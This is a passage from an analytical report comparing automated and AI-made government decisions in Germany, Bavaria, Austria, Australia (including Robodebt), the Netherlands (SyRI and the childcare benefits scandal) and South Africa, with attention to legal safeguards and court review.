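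One objection was that similar taxpayers ended up in different classes because each official chose and weighted the criteria. The other was that rating someone properly took too much effort. An official had to look at the whole case over several years, whereas the filter was meant to limit officials to single items. The work also seemed to change little, since only 102 (5.4%) of the 1,906 assessments in which a rating was due for review led to a new class. The auditors wanted clearer criteria for the time being and, later, software that would rate taxpayers from data it already held.

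The state tax authority disagreed. It argued that people's trustworthiness seldom changes, that a person has to judge their behaviour, and that farms in particular did not yet supply data a computer could use. The 5.4% is also weak evidence because officials did not have to record their reviews, so nobody could tell whether they had confirmed the old class or not reviewed it at all.

In 2012 the federal auditors wanted officials to look over more of each return. In 2021 the state auditors considered an overall review contrary to the system's purpose. The later view may well be right, because the two bodies were examining different tasks and businesses had since begun to file their accounts electronically. But the change would also fit a shifting baseline, in which reading the whole file counts as extra work once offices check only single items.

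### Two rules for the rest of government

The 2016 act also allowed other offices to fully automate decisions. For social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code follows the tax rule and lets offices issue decisions entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. If a person states relevant facts that the automatic procedure would not pick up, the office must take them into account.

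Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers most other federal offices, is much stricter. An office may leave a decision to a computer only if a legal provision allows it in that field. The office must also have neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement", which is leeway, respected by the courts, in applying a vague legal term. An office could therefore use a computer to charge a fixed fee, but not to decide whether to waive the fee because of hardship.

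Under these conditions, an office cannot quietly extend automation to a new field just because it has bought the software, or to a discretionary decision by calling it routine. The federal limits were still in force in September 2026, when *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared them with Austria's new law.

### Bavaria lets AI exercise discretion

Bavaria has dropped both limits for its own offices. On 2 December 2026 the state parliament passed the Fifth Modernisation Act with the votes of the two governing parties, the CSU and the Free Voters. Until then, an official had to decide every case that involved discretion.

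The Bavarian government's July bill, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), changed about forty laws and regulations, many on matters such as certified copies of school reports. Two sentences in the state's Administrative Procedure Act deal with automation. Article 10 permits fully automatic procedures and the use of artificial intelligence "subject to other provisions", and Article 35 allows an office to issue a decision entirely by automatic means.

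Neither sentence mentions discretion. Bavaria made the change by leaving out the federal conditions. The federal act permits full automation only where a provision allows it, while the Bavarian act permits it unless a provision forbids it. State offices generally follow their own state's procedure act even when they carry out federal law, so the change can also affect decisions under federal statutes, but tax and social benefits have their own procedural codes.

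The government's reason was that AI could decide "more efficiently, faster and more consistently" in certain areas, as ANTENNE BAYERN's *Was darf KI?* reported. Its examples included simple building permits, approvals for events and vehicle registration. It planned to create the legal basis first and had not decided where or when offices would use the new power. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reported that Florian Herrmann, the minister who runs the state chancellery, also named grants and public procurement as sensible places to start.

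The bill lists "none" under "alternatives". That entry covers the whole package, so it does not prove that nobody considered a narrower rule on AI. But the federal act offered a narrower rule, and the government could also have opened only a few named fields, such as simple building permits, to AI decisions.

Consistency is an awkward reason for automating discretion, because legislatures give officials discretion so that they can respond to differences between cases. Software that makes officials' decisions more uniform is useful if the decisions vary because of prejudice or mood, but harmful if they vary because of the facts of each case. The government offered no evidence about which is more common in Bavaria.

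Herrmann argued more persuasively that people also make mistakes, including decisions that courts later overturn, and that AI would give officials more knowledge to draw on. That would support using AI to advise officials at least as well as it would support letting AI decide. Herrmann also said that doubting AI in public offices followed the same logic as opposing e-mail thirty years ago. The comparison is weak because e-mail delivers a decision that someone has already made.

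The main safeguard is that people can still go to court. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the act a "blank cheque for AI" with no limits and no transparency for citizens. He accepted automation in standard procedures but wanted humans to make decisions where experience and tact matter. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits, which would move the bureaucracy into the courts. The far-right AfD also voted against the act.

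Bavaria's administrative judges, who would hear those lawsuits, had objected in July. In *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen doubted that an AI system working with probabilities could weigh the interests in a particular case or supply the reasons that the law requires for a discretionary decision. A German court reviewing such a decision examines whether the office stayed within its power and considered the right things, but does not replace the office's discretion with its own. The judges asked which considerations a court should examine if nobody can tell how the system reached its result.

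A language model can write a fluent statement of reasons, but this would not fully answer the judges. A court needs to know that the stated reasons produced the decision, and a text the model writes afterwards may not show that. Officials could reduce the problem by writing down in advance how to weigh common circumstances. The software would then apply criteria that a court can examine, but this would remove much of the freedom to respond to the individual case.

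The Bavarian judges also rejected the claim that the change cuts red tape, since the office still has to check the same conditions. They thought only simpler laws and better-equipped offices would speed up procedures. The union ver.di had also asked for more staff ten years earlier, though it had more to gain from this than the judges did.

### Austria starts by giving people money

Austria began with benefits. Since 2015, parents of a child born there have usually received family allowance without applying. Since 2017, tax offices have also assessed many employees who file no return but are due a refund. Like the Dutch child benefit office, both services reach some people who would never have applied.

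In 2026 the government proposed to make this a general method. The *Erläuterungen*, the official notes on the draft, cite the two services as existing examples of "no-stop procedures", which an office starts and completes without an application. They list better access to benefits and administrative savings as advantages.

In the same draft, the government proposed letting people file applications through chatbots, which Linz and Vienna already used to answer questions. A chatbot could also take over the office's duty to guide people through a procedure. According to the notes, this would leave a better record because the system would store the whole conversation, whereas an official makes only a short note, and only when necessary.

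The largest change concerned section 18(3) of Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act, which required a person to approve every decision. The notes acknowledge that full automation is incompatible with this rule and propose changing it because automated systems can contribute substantially to "procedural economy".

### An objection afterwards instead of approval beforehand

The National Council, the main chamber of Austria's parliament, passed the amendment on 23 September 2026 with the votes of the conservative ÖVP, the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS. The far-right FPÖ and the Greens voted against it. According to Cornelißen, the Federal Council's consent was expected to be a formality, and the rules take effect at the end of the day on which the government officially publishes the act.

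The new section 18a lets offices issue written decisions automatically, with either a rule-based system or AI. The responsible ministry chooses the types of case by regulation. If it hasn't, an individual office may issue its own regulation. The office has to publish the list of case types on its website, and it may automate only procedures that begin afterwards.

The office must keep a "decisive influence" over the process. This requires at least the following:

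- someone can trace technically how the system works, which for AI includes its training data;
- the office, or one above it, has tested the system and documented the test;
- staff can stop a case and pass it to a person for as long as this is technically possible;
- officials keep checking the system, in practice by sampling its decisions.

Each letter states that a computer made the decision. The recipient has two weeks to object and need not give a reason. An objection cancels the decision, and a person must make a new one, which the recipient can challenge in court. Parliament designed this right to satisfy Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation.

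Section 18a does not exclude discretionary decisions. Under the notes to the bill, an office may automate such a decision if, for example, the administration has fixed in advance how to use its discretion. Under the notes, offices are also expected to rule out systems that keep learning while in use, but the act itself does not include this.

| | German federal act | Bavarian bill | Austrian act |
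|---|---|---|---|
| What opens a field to automation | A specific legal provision | Nothing further, unless another provision forbids it | A regulation by the ministry or the office |
| Discretionary decisions | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| New decision by a person on request | Not in section 35a | Not in the two new sentences | Within two weeks, without giving reasons |

The government defended the reform as a way to save time. In its press release, *Verfassungsausschuss beschließt umfassende Verwaltungsreform* (APA-OTS, 2026), it promised faster mass procedures and more time for complex cases. In the debate, Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, said that technology would support the administration, not replace it. He gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples, according to parliament's report, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*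 (APA-OTS, 2026). Muna Duzdar, a Social Democrat, denied that the aim was to have AI handle cases independently.

The critics replied that these limits were not in the bill. Markus Tschank of the FPÖ called it an advance authorisation for AI decisions without clear boundaries. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens complained that offices rather than parliament would choose what to automate, and that nobody had settled who was responsible for errors. The Austrian Economic Chamber, a business body, had spoken of "simple and standardised mass procedures", but the digital rights group epicenter.works (2026) pointed out that the bill contained no such restriction. The group accepted that AI could make offices more efficient but wanted people to keep the final responsibility. Its response to the draft would have allowed full automation only in narrow exceptions.

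The critics are right about what the text allows. A ministry may well start with only simple fee notices, but it can add harder cases later by regulation, without asking parliament again.

The right to object is stronger than an ordinary appeal because it takes little effort and the person objecting does not have to find the error. But it still depends on people noticing within two weeks that something is wrong. As with the American figures on disability appeals, a low number of objections would not prove that the decisions were correct. An objection also cancels the decision, so someone who has received a smaller grant than she expected may prefer to keep it rather than object.

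People who receive automated fines do not have this right, which is the strongest protection, and have to use the existing remedies. Offices may cancel or change an automated decision on their own initiative within two months, for instance after an error in a whole batch. This makes mass errors easier to correct, but Zorba objected that people could not rely on the letter they had received.

### Which steps relied on earlier ones

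Germany's tax reform openly built on existing practice in the tax offices. The states had run the filters for years, the auditors had found that this broke section 88, and the ministry set out to give the filters a legal basis. Austria's notes contain a smaller case of the same kind. To save money, some authorities had stopped enclosing payment slips with fines, and the government wanted to legalise the practice.

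Austria also cited family allowance and employee tax assessment as models, but only for procedures without an application. Those services approve payments automatically, which is rung 4 on the ladder of delegation. Section 18a also covers refusals and fines, and its justification in the general part of the notes on the draft is procedural economy. The fact that voters like receiving family allowance without a form does not mean they agree to let a computer refuse a grant. Putting both kinds of automation in one bill made them harder to separate. APA-OTS reported that Veit Dengler, an independent member who thought the risks of AI too high, still praised the no-stop procedures.

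Bavaria's bill describes the four Modernisation Acts before it as earlier rounds of cutting red tape, not as successful trials of automation. The cabinet had already started on a sixth act when parliament passed the fifth. The government promised to create the legal basis and then continue from there, which suggests that later steps will rely on the fifth act.

A shortage of staff could also be the common cause of these sequences, since short-staffed offices will want better software whether or not they have automated anything before. The tax case is the best evidence that one step led to another, because the filters created the legal problem that the 2016 reform removed. The link between Austria's family allowance and its automated refusals is much weaker, since the government could have proposed section 18a without the earlier services.

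The Austrian right to object may also make it easier to return to human decision-making. An official has to redo every contested decision, so an office must keep staff who can do this. If objections are rare, though, it will need only a few such staff, and they may get little practice.

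## Australia: automated welfare debts and what followed

Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as an official's. This avoids a question that lawyers had to work out in Germany when tax offices began to assess people by computer, namely when the office had formed its will. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and each one counts in law as the head's own. By 2024, federal statutes contained 46 such provisions, according to a University of Technology Sydney submission to parliament, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). Parliament had added them one by one, many without safeguards.

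A provision like this lets software act in place of an official but gives it no wider powers than the official had. If the law requires evidence before anyone can claim a debt, that requirement still applies when software makes the claim.

For a long time automation served Australian welfare offices well. In *The Automated Welfare State*, Carney (2023) credits the early computer systems at Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, with saving a lot of work and preventing some of the worst errors while the government drastically cut staff and lost many of its most skilled officials. Claimants complained mainly that they could not understand the results. Two programs for calculating debts printed pages of arithmetic and acronyms designed for internal use, and hurried officials often missed typing errors in those pages. By the time the government automated debt recovery, Centrelink had fewer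 people who could spot a bad calculation.

### How Robodebt produced debts

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. In its automated form it worked in four steps:

1. **Data matching.** Software compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had reported to Centrelink each fortnight.
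2. **A letter.** If the totals differed, Centrelink asked the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure.
3. **Averaging.** If the person did not reply, or could not supply enough payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the period of employment that the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
4. **A debt.** The software recalculated the benefit from this average and Centrelink demanded the difference.

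Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Officials picked out about 20,000 mismatches a year to investigate, and they could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, it was sending notices at roughly fifty times the old rate of investigations, with more than 20,000 going out each week according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian law journal LSJ.

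The change also shifted the burden of proof. An agency that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists, but under Robodebt people had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. Data matching can work differently. Carney contrasts Robodebt with Swedish student welfare, where case officers explained the figures and gave people an immediate chance to correct them.

### An averaging example

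Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100. A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, earns A$2,000 in each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, and for the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives the full benefit. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 and enters the whole year as her period of employment.

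| While she was out of work | Her real position | The software's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | None | A$5,850 |

The software uses the correct total for her yearly income but assigns A$13,000 of wages she earned in months when she claimed nothing to months when she was on benefits. Averaging is accurate for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for casual and seasonal workers or people between jobs, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

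### The promised savings and the bill

The government announced the scheme in its 2015 budget and expected it to save about A$1.7 billion over five years. Later budgets raised the target.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement of a class action against the government. He found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had already begun to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and the settlement added A$112 million. Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the history of Australian social security.

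A public inquiry later produced new evidence, and the claimants reopened their case. Under a second settlement, about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, which the government is due to pay before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Katherine Prygodicz, who started the class action, had twice faced demands over a debt of more than A$14,000. Other people went without food, and some died by suicide.

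The inquiry estimated that the scheme cost the government over A$500 million more than it brought in, even before the second settlement. An efficiency justification is a forecast, and this one was wrong even if only public money counts. Checking whether the debts were real would have given enough reason to reject the scheme, without any need to weigh savings against suffering.

### Why it took four years to stop

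The law sets the benefit fortnight by fortnight, so a yearly income average cannot by itself show that anyone was overpaid in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded this in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped relying on averages alone.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might not fit the legislation. The proposal that ministers took to cabinet in 2015 nevertheless described the scheme as needing no new law. A bill would have taken time, and the Senate might have rejected it.

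The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, examined why so many checks had failed, including government lawyers, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator. Holmes found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" (quoted in the banking regulator APRA's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). She also criticised the rush to introduce the scheme.

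Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that many of the tribunal's first-level decisions rejected income averaging. The department did not appeal, so no higher ruling followed, and the tribunal did not usually publish its first-level decisions. The department could therefore cancel one person's debt and keep charging everyone else. Carney describes this as the government gaming the system, and says tribunals corrected only 0.05% of wrong robodebts.

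Staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe, and in 2017 she wrote to the head of her department. Officials who still handled cases could recognise a false debt but had no power to change the design that produced it.

Robodebt therefore failed because it lacked legal authority. Australia has no national bill of rights, and its courts do not generally test administrative measures for proportionality. No judge had to decide whether A$1.7 billion in savings could justify wrongly charging a given number of people. The scheme had moved from a departmental idea through cabinet and into the budget on efficiency arguments, without a proportionality test. So a ratchet can operate without such a test, although the test may still strengthen it. Parliament can also respond to a ruling that a scheme lacks legal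 authority by legislating to provide it.

### The legal framework that has not arrived

In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. One was to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

Officials consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In August 2025 they were still "considering" a framework, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported.

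Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep people accountable for them, and would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site OPAX.

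Two smaller changes have gone further. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the federal privacy act must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. The other change is in how the government prepares new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a system making decisions under a statute needs express authority from parliament.

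This directly addresses what went wrong with Robodebt, and it should at least bring such schemes into public debate before they start. But a department can satisfy it by asking for broad powers.

### Penalties for jobseekers

Australia was using software to classify unemployed people long before Robodebt. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses a statistical model to predict who is likely to stay out of work, and the result affects how much help each person gets. Caseworkers had little discretion to override the result, although a health professional could reassess people in special circumstances. Caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use similar tools but make the final decision themselves.

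The system survived with few basic changes for nearly twenty years after researchers first raised concerns. Carney cites research that attributes its survival mainly to its low cost and to path dependence, meaning that earlier choices had made alternatives harder to adopt. This is the closest the Australian evidence comes to showing a ratchet, in which a system persists because it is hard to reverse. Carney adds a third reason, the government's reluctance to design services with the people who use them.

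Software can also stop a reform from taking effect after parliament has passed it. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations can have their payments suspended or cancelled. In 2022 parliament gave officials more discretion over cancellations, but the computer system kept applying the earlier approach. In an August 2025 report titled "When the law is changed but the system isn't", the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had cancelled payments unlawfully.

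Australian lawmakers restored some discretion to officials but the automation remained, whereas in the Netherlands lawmakers had removed discretion and automation followed. Restoring discretion in law does not help claimants until someone rebuilds the software and gives officials time to use that discretion.

The department suspended the most severe penalties, some of them for more than two years. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department confirmed they would resume the following week. It promised IT changes and better guidance and training, but welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. The long suspension is evidence against a strict ratchet, since the government showed it could do without these penalties. But it treated the suspension as time for repairs and went back to much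 the same system.

### An algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Older Australians who need publicly funded care see an assessor, who enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level. For care at home, another sets the person's priority. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes this second algorithm as using written rules rather than a learned model.

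The assessor cannot change the result, even if it looks clinically wrong, and so is not reviewing it. The process still resembles a recommendation on the ladder of delegation, because a trained person meets the applicant and completes the form.

The government has serious reasons for wanting a standard method. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for 53.5 days on average. The health department also argues that funding is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and fairly. If assessors could freely overrule the algorithm, two people with the same needs might get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor.

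The critics doubt that the algorithm measures needs well enough to deserve this authority. It combines 11 separate tests, each with its own error rate, and an article in Aged Care Insite argues that the errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. Fewer than 43% would get the wrong amount, because some errors would cancel out or leave the funding level unchanged. Still, the accuracy of the separate tests is a poor guide to the accuracy of the total, which someone has to measure directly.

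Nobody has published such a measurement. Brennan and colleagues report that people had made 834 requests for review by March 2026. The Aged Care Guide (2026), an information service for older people, lists the outcomes of some of them. Reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they examined on the merits. As with the American disability appeals, this rate shows little about the people who never asked for a review.

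On 26 October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings:

- The department had not complied with two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them.
- Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results. The department released details of the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was unclear whether outside experts could reproduce results from them.
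- The department pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023 and to more than 200,000 later assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that both the software and the law had changed since those trials.

The Ombudsman did not check the algorithm's results for clinical accuracy, so the findings establish poor administration but not a high error rate.

The Ombudsman wanted a law allowing officials to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower route for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. The opposition has introduced a bill to restore the human override, and on 26 November a parliamentary committee also recommended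 a human override, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

The department could let assessors override the algorithm and still keep decisions consistent by requiring written reasons and checking the cases of anyone who overrules it unusually often. It would also learn where the algorithm fails, which it cannot do while assessors have to accept every result. In a country with a proportionality test, a claimant could propose this as a less restrictive alternative, but older people in Australia have to persuade a minister or parliament to adopt it.

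### Disability support: a shelved plan and a broader law

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for the support of people with permanent and significant disabilities. In 2021 the agency that runs it planned to score applicants with standard tests and match each person to one of 400 template budgets. The agency wanted to save staff and time, but it also argued that the existing process unfairly favoured people who could obtain good, recent medical reports. Critics called the plan "robo-planning" and feared it would lead to smaller budgets that ignored individual needs. The agency dropped the plan in July 2021.

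An older benefit, the Invalid Pension, had already moved to scoring in the 1990s. People had qualified by showing that they were 85% incapable of work, but the government replaced this individual assessment with points for types of impairment. Together with related changes, this considerably reduced the number who qualified. The points test did not require a computer, but software can apply one much more easily than it can assess a person's capacity for work.

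In September 2025 the government announced that standard assessment would return to the NDIS in a new form. Staff would interview people using a questionnaire called I-CAN, which would then generate a budget. According to Brennan and colleagues, staff would lose the power to amend the budget and could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency denied that the system was automated, because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues answer that a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome, a view the aged-care dispute supports.

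The government's next NDIS bill, as introduced in 2026, went much further. It would let the agency's chief executive use computer programs even for actions that involve discretion, an evaluative judgement or the forming of a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. A minister could extend automation to further parts of the scheme by regulation, as in Austria. If the computer made a mistake, the bill would let only the chief executive personally substitute a better decision, and nobody could compel the chief executive to consider a request. In Austria, anyone who objects is entitled to a new decision made by a person.

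The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026) described the purpose more modestly, as automating administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments, with suitable oversight. The government also argued that a computer could make a recommendation and leave the final decision to a person, but the bill as introduced did not require this. Every example of automation in the bill's explanatory notes involved rejecting a claim. Brennan and colleagues would have allowed automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person affected, which would have kept most of these powers on the ladder's fourth rung.

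In July the government added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and it became law the next day (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026). The automation powers were to take effect a week after that (People with Disability Australia, *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next*, 2026). The government expected its NDIS changes as a whole to save A$37.8 billion over four years (SBS News, *NDIS reforms set to become law*, 2026). Most of that would come from cuts to support, so the figure does not measure what automation saves, but it does show how much budget pressure lay behind a bill that also widened the powers to automate.

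Robodebt influenced this law. Under late changes listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must tell people that a debt exists and why, and give participants 28 days to respond. If it decides to recover the money, it must explain how and why it reached that decision. Robodebt's letters also invited people to reply, so the chance to respond alone would not have stopped the scheme. The duty to explain might have done more, because an honest explanation would have shown people that the government had estimated their fortnightly income from a yearly total.

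## The Netherlands and South Africa: welfare systems that courts rejected

Courts in the Netherlands and South Africa examined the reasons their governments gave for automated welfare checks and ruled against both governments, although South Africa has appealed. In Australia, no court had to weigh Robodebt's savings against the harm it did.

### How SyRI looked for fraud

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked the databases of Dutch public bodies to find people who might be cheating on benefits, taxes or labour law. It grew out of older practice, which The Hague District Court (2020) traced in its judgment. In 2003 municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and others agreed to run joint fraud teams. In 2005 a project called Waterproof began using water consumption figures in 65 municipalities to check welfare recipients' living situations. After the data protection regulator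 criticised this, investigators moved the matching into a closed environment known as the "black box". As with Germany's tax filters, the law came after the practice, and SyRI got its own legal basis only in 2014.

A SyRI project had four stages:

1. Two or more public bodies asked the Minister of Social Affairs to approve a project, and named the data and the risk model they wanted to use.
2. A foundation that handles data for municipalities replaced the names with codes, combined the files and ran them against the model. Each risk indicator carried points, with more points for rarer ones, and a total above a fixed cut-off produced a possible hit.
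3. The foundation restored the names behind the hits. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate then went through them and removed false ones.
4. The minister sent the participating bodies a "risk report" on each person who remained.

SyRI was used for triage, not to refuse benefits, and officials had to investigate before they could act on a report. But the minister could keep a report for two years, and nobody had to notify the person it concerned. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including tax, debts, schooling and health insurance. The court found it "hard to imagine" any type of personal data that SyRI could not use.

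### What the court accepted

Several civil rights groups sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only for a legitimate aim and only as far as is necessary and proportionate, so the court applied much the same criteria as those in the four-step test.

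The Dutch government won most of the early points in the case. The judges said that fraud undermines the solidarity behind social security, and they agreed that the state should use new technology to link and analyse data in order to fight it. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute these figures.

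The claimants argued that the SyRI projects had produced no results. The court replied that European case law does not require a state to establish beforehand that a measure works. The claimants also proposed, as an alternative, demanding more proof when people apply so that there would be less to investigate later. The court held that they had presented too few facts to show that this would be enough.

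SyRI therefore passed these steps without any evidence that it caught much fraud. A government will rarely lose at this point if it can rely on the size of a problem and leave its opponents to prove that another solution would work.

### The secret risk model

The judges found that the law did not strike a fair balance, chiefly because of secrecy. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the judges, because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. It told them that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, but they could not check this. They accepted that the state was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

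They also could not see how the inspectorate had tested the model. The state had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem neighbourhoods, and the judges saw a risk that the system would make links based on low income or an immigrant background. They objected that nobody outside the government could rule out discrimination, though they did not find that any had occurred. Analysts removed false hits, but this did not solve the problem because the way they selected them was also secret.

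The system also lacked an independent body to review each project as a whole before it started. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had not assessed the privacy risks of each project separately, although it had run only five projects since the law took effect.

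The result depended largely on which side the court held missing evidence against. Nobody had shown whether SyRI worked, and the court counted this against the claimants. It counted the lack of evidence about the model's fairness against the state, which had withheld the information that would have settled the question.

The judgment doesn't ban secret models. The court said the law failed to provide insight into the model "or at least" other legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy. A government could try to meet that condition by letting an independent inspector see the model while hiding it from the public.

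### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public in the same years, and people often confuse it with SyRI. It involved a different system at a different agency, and the SyRI judgment did not deal with it.

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office paid working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications by their risk of error, and it sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. For some years one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory. The officials who received an application were not told why it had scored highly.

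Officials also found suspects without the model. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could treat all its customers as suspects, and in one such case they stopped the payments of about 300 parents.

The recovery rules turned small errors into large debts. If a parent received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution, the office would reclaim the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the office's reading of the law until October 2019. If officials thought the parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they also refused her an ordinary payment plan. *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (Ranchordás, 2024) describes both this scandal and Robodebt as cases in which governments punished thousands of people as fraudsters although they had never intended to commit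 fraud.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and the standard compensation was €30,000.

Nobody can divide the harm exactly between software, law and officials, but considering one change at a time helps separate their effects. If the office had picked files at random and kept its recovery rule, foreign parents would have faced fewer unfair checks, but the parent in the example would still have owed €10,000. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the unproven amount, she would have owed €200, though the model would still have discriminated. So the law, and the way officials and judges read it, caused most of the financial ruin,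 while the model helped determine who faced it. In Robodebt, by contrast, the software's calculation created the false debts.

Parliament changed the benefits law in 2020 so that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount and make exceptions in cases of hardship. This gave officials back some discretion, whereas officials handling Dutch speeding fines had lost it. Ranchordás warns against expecting too much from such exceptions, because large numbers of them would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. That concern is fair for the hardship clause but not for proportionate recovery, which is a general rule that software can apply as easily as the old one.

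### What Dutch agencies may still do

Privacy First, one of the claimants, notes that the SyRI judgment is final because the government did not appeal. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using the system in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

The court set aside only the provisions that dealt with SyRI. It did not strike down section 64 of the same act, which obliges agencies in an anti-fraud partnership to share the data they need. It also said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8. The state had cited earlier cases in which Dutch courts accepted data matching to select people for inspection, but the judges distinguished those cases because they involved limited data and objective criteria. The court declined to order the state to publish its risk models or to destroy all the data it had collected.

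Since March 2025 the Netherlands has also had a broader data-sharing act, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden. It lets public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool and analyse personal data on a large scale through four named partnerships. These deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people whose problems involve both care and public safety. Opponents nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI", but the act does not directly replace SyRI, since its partnerships were not set up for routine benefit checks.

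The act also contains safeguards of the kind that SyRI lacked. A person has to check the result of an automated analysis before the partners receive it, and the partners may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace. The judgment can therefore be read as instructions for drafting the next law. This is how judicial review is supposed to work, and the safeguards may protect people. But it also means that a government can lose a case on proportionality and then use the judgment to gain wider powers.

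### South Africa's grant for people without income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. It paid R350 a month to unemployed adults under 60, and now pays R370, about US$23. The government set it up quickly, and more than 16 million people benefited in the early stages. With offices closed, an agency that had to interview each applicant could hardly have done that, so automation helped claimants.

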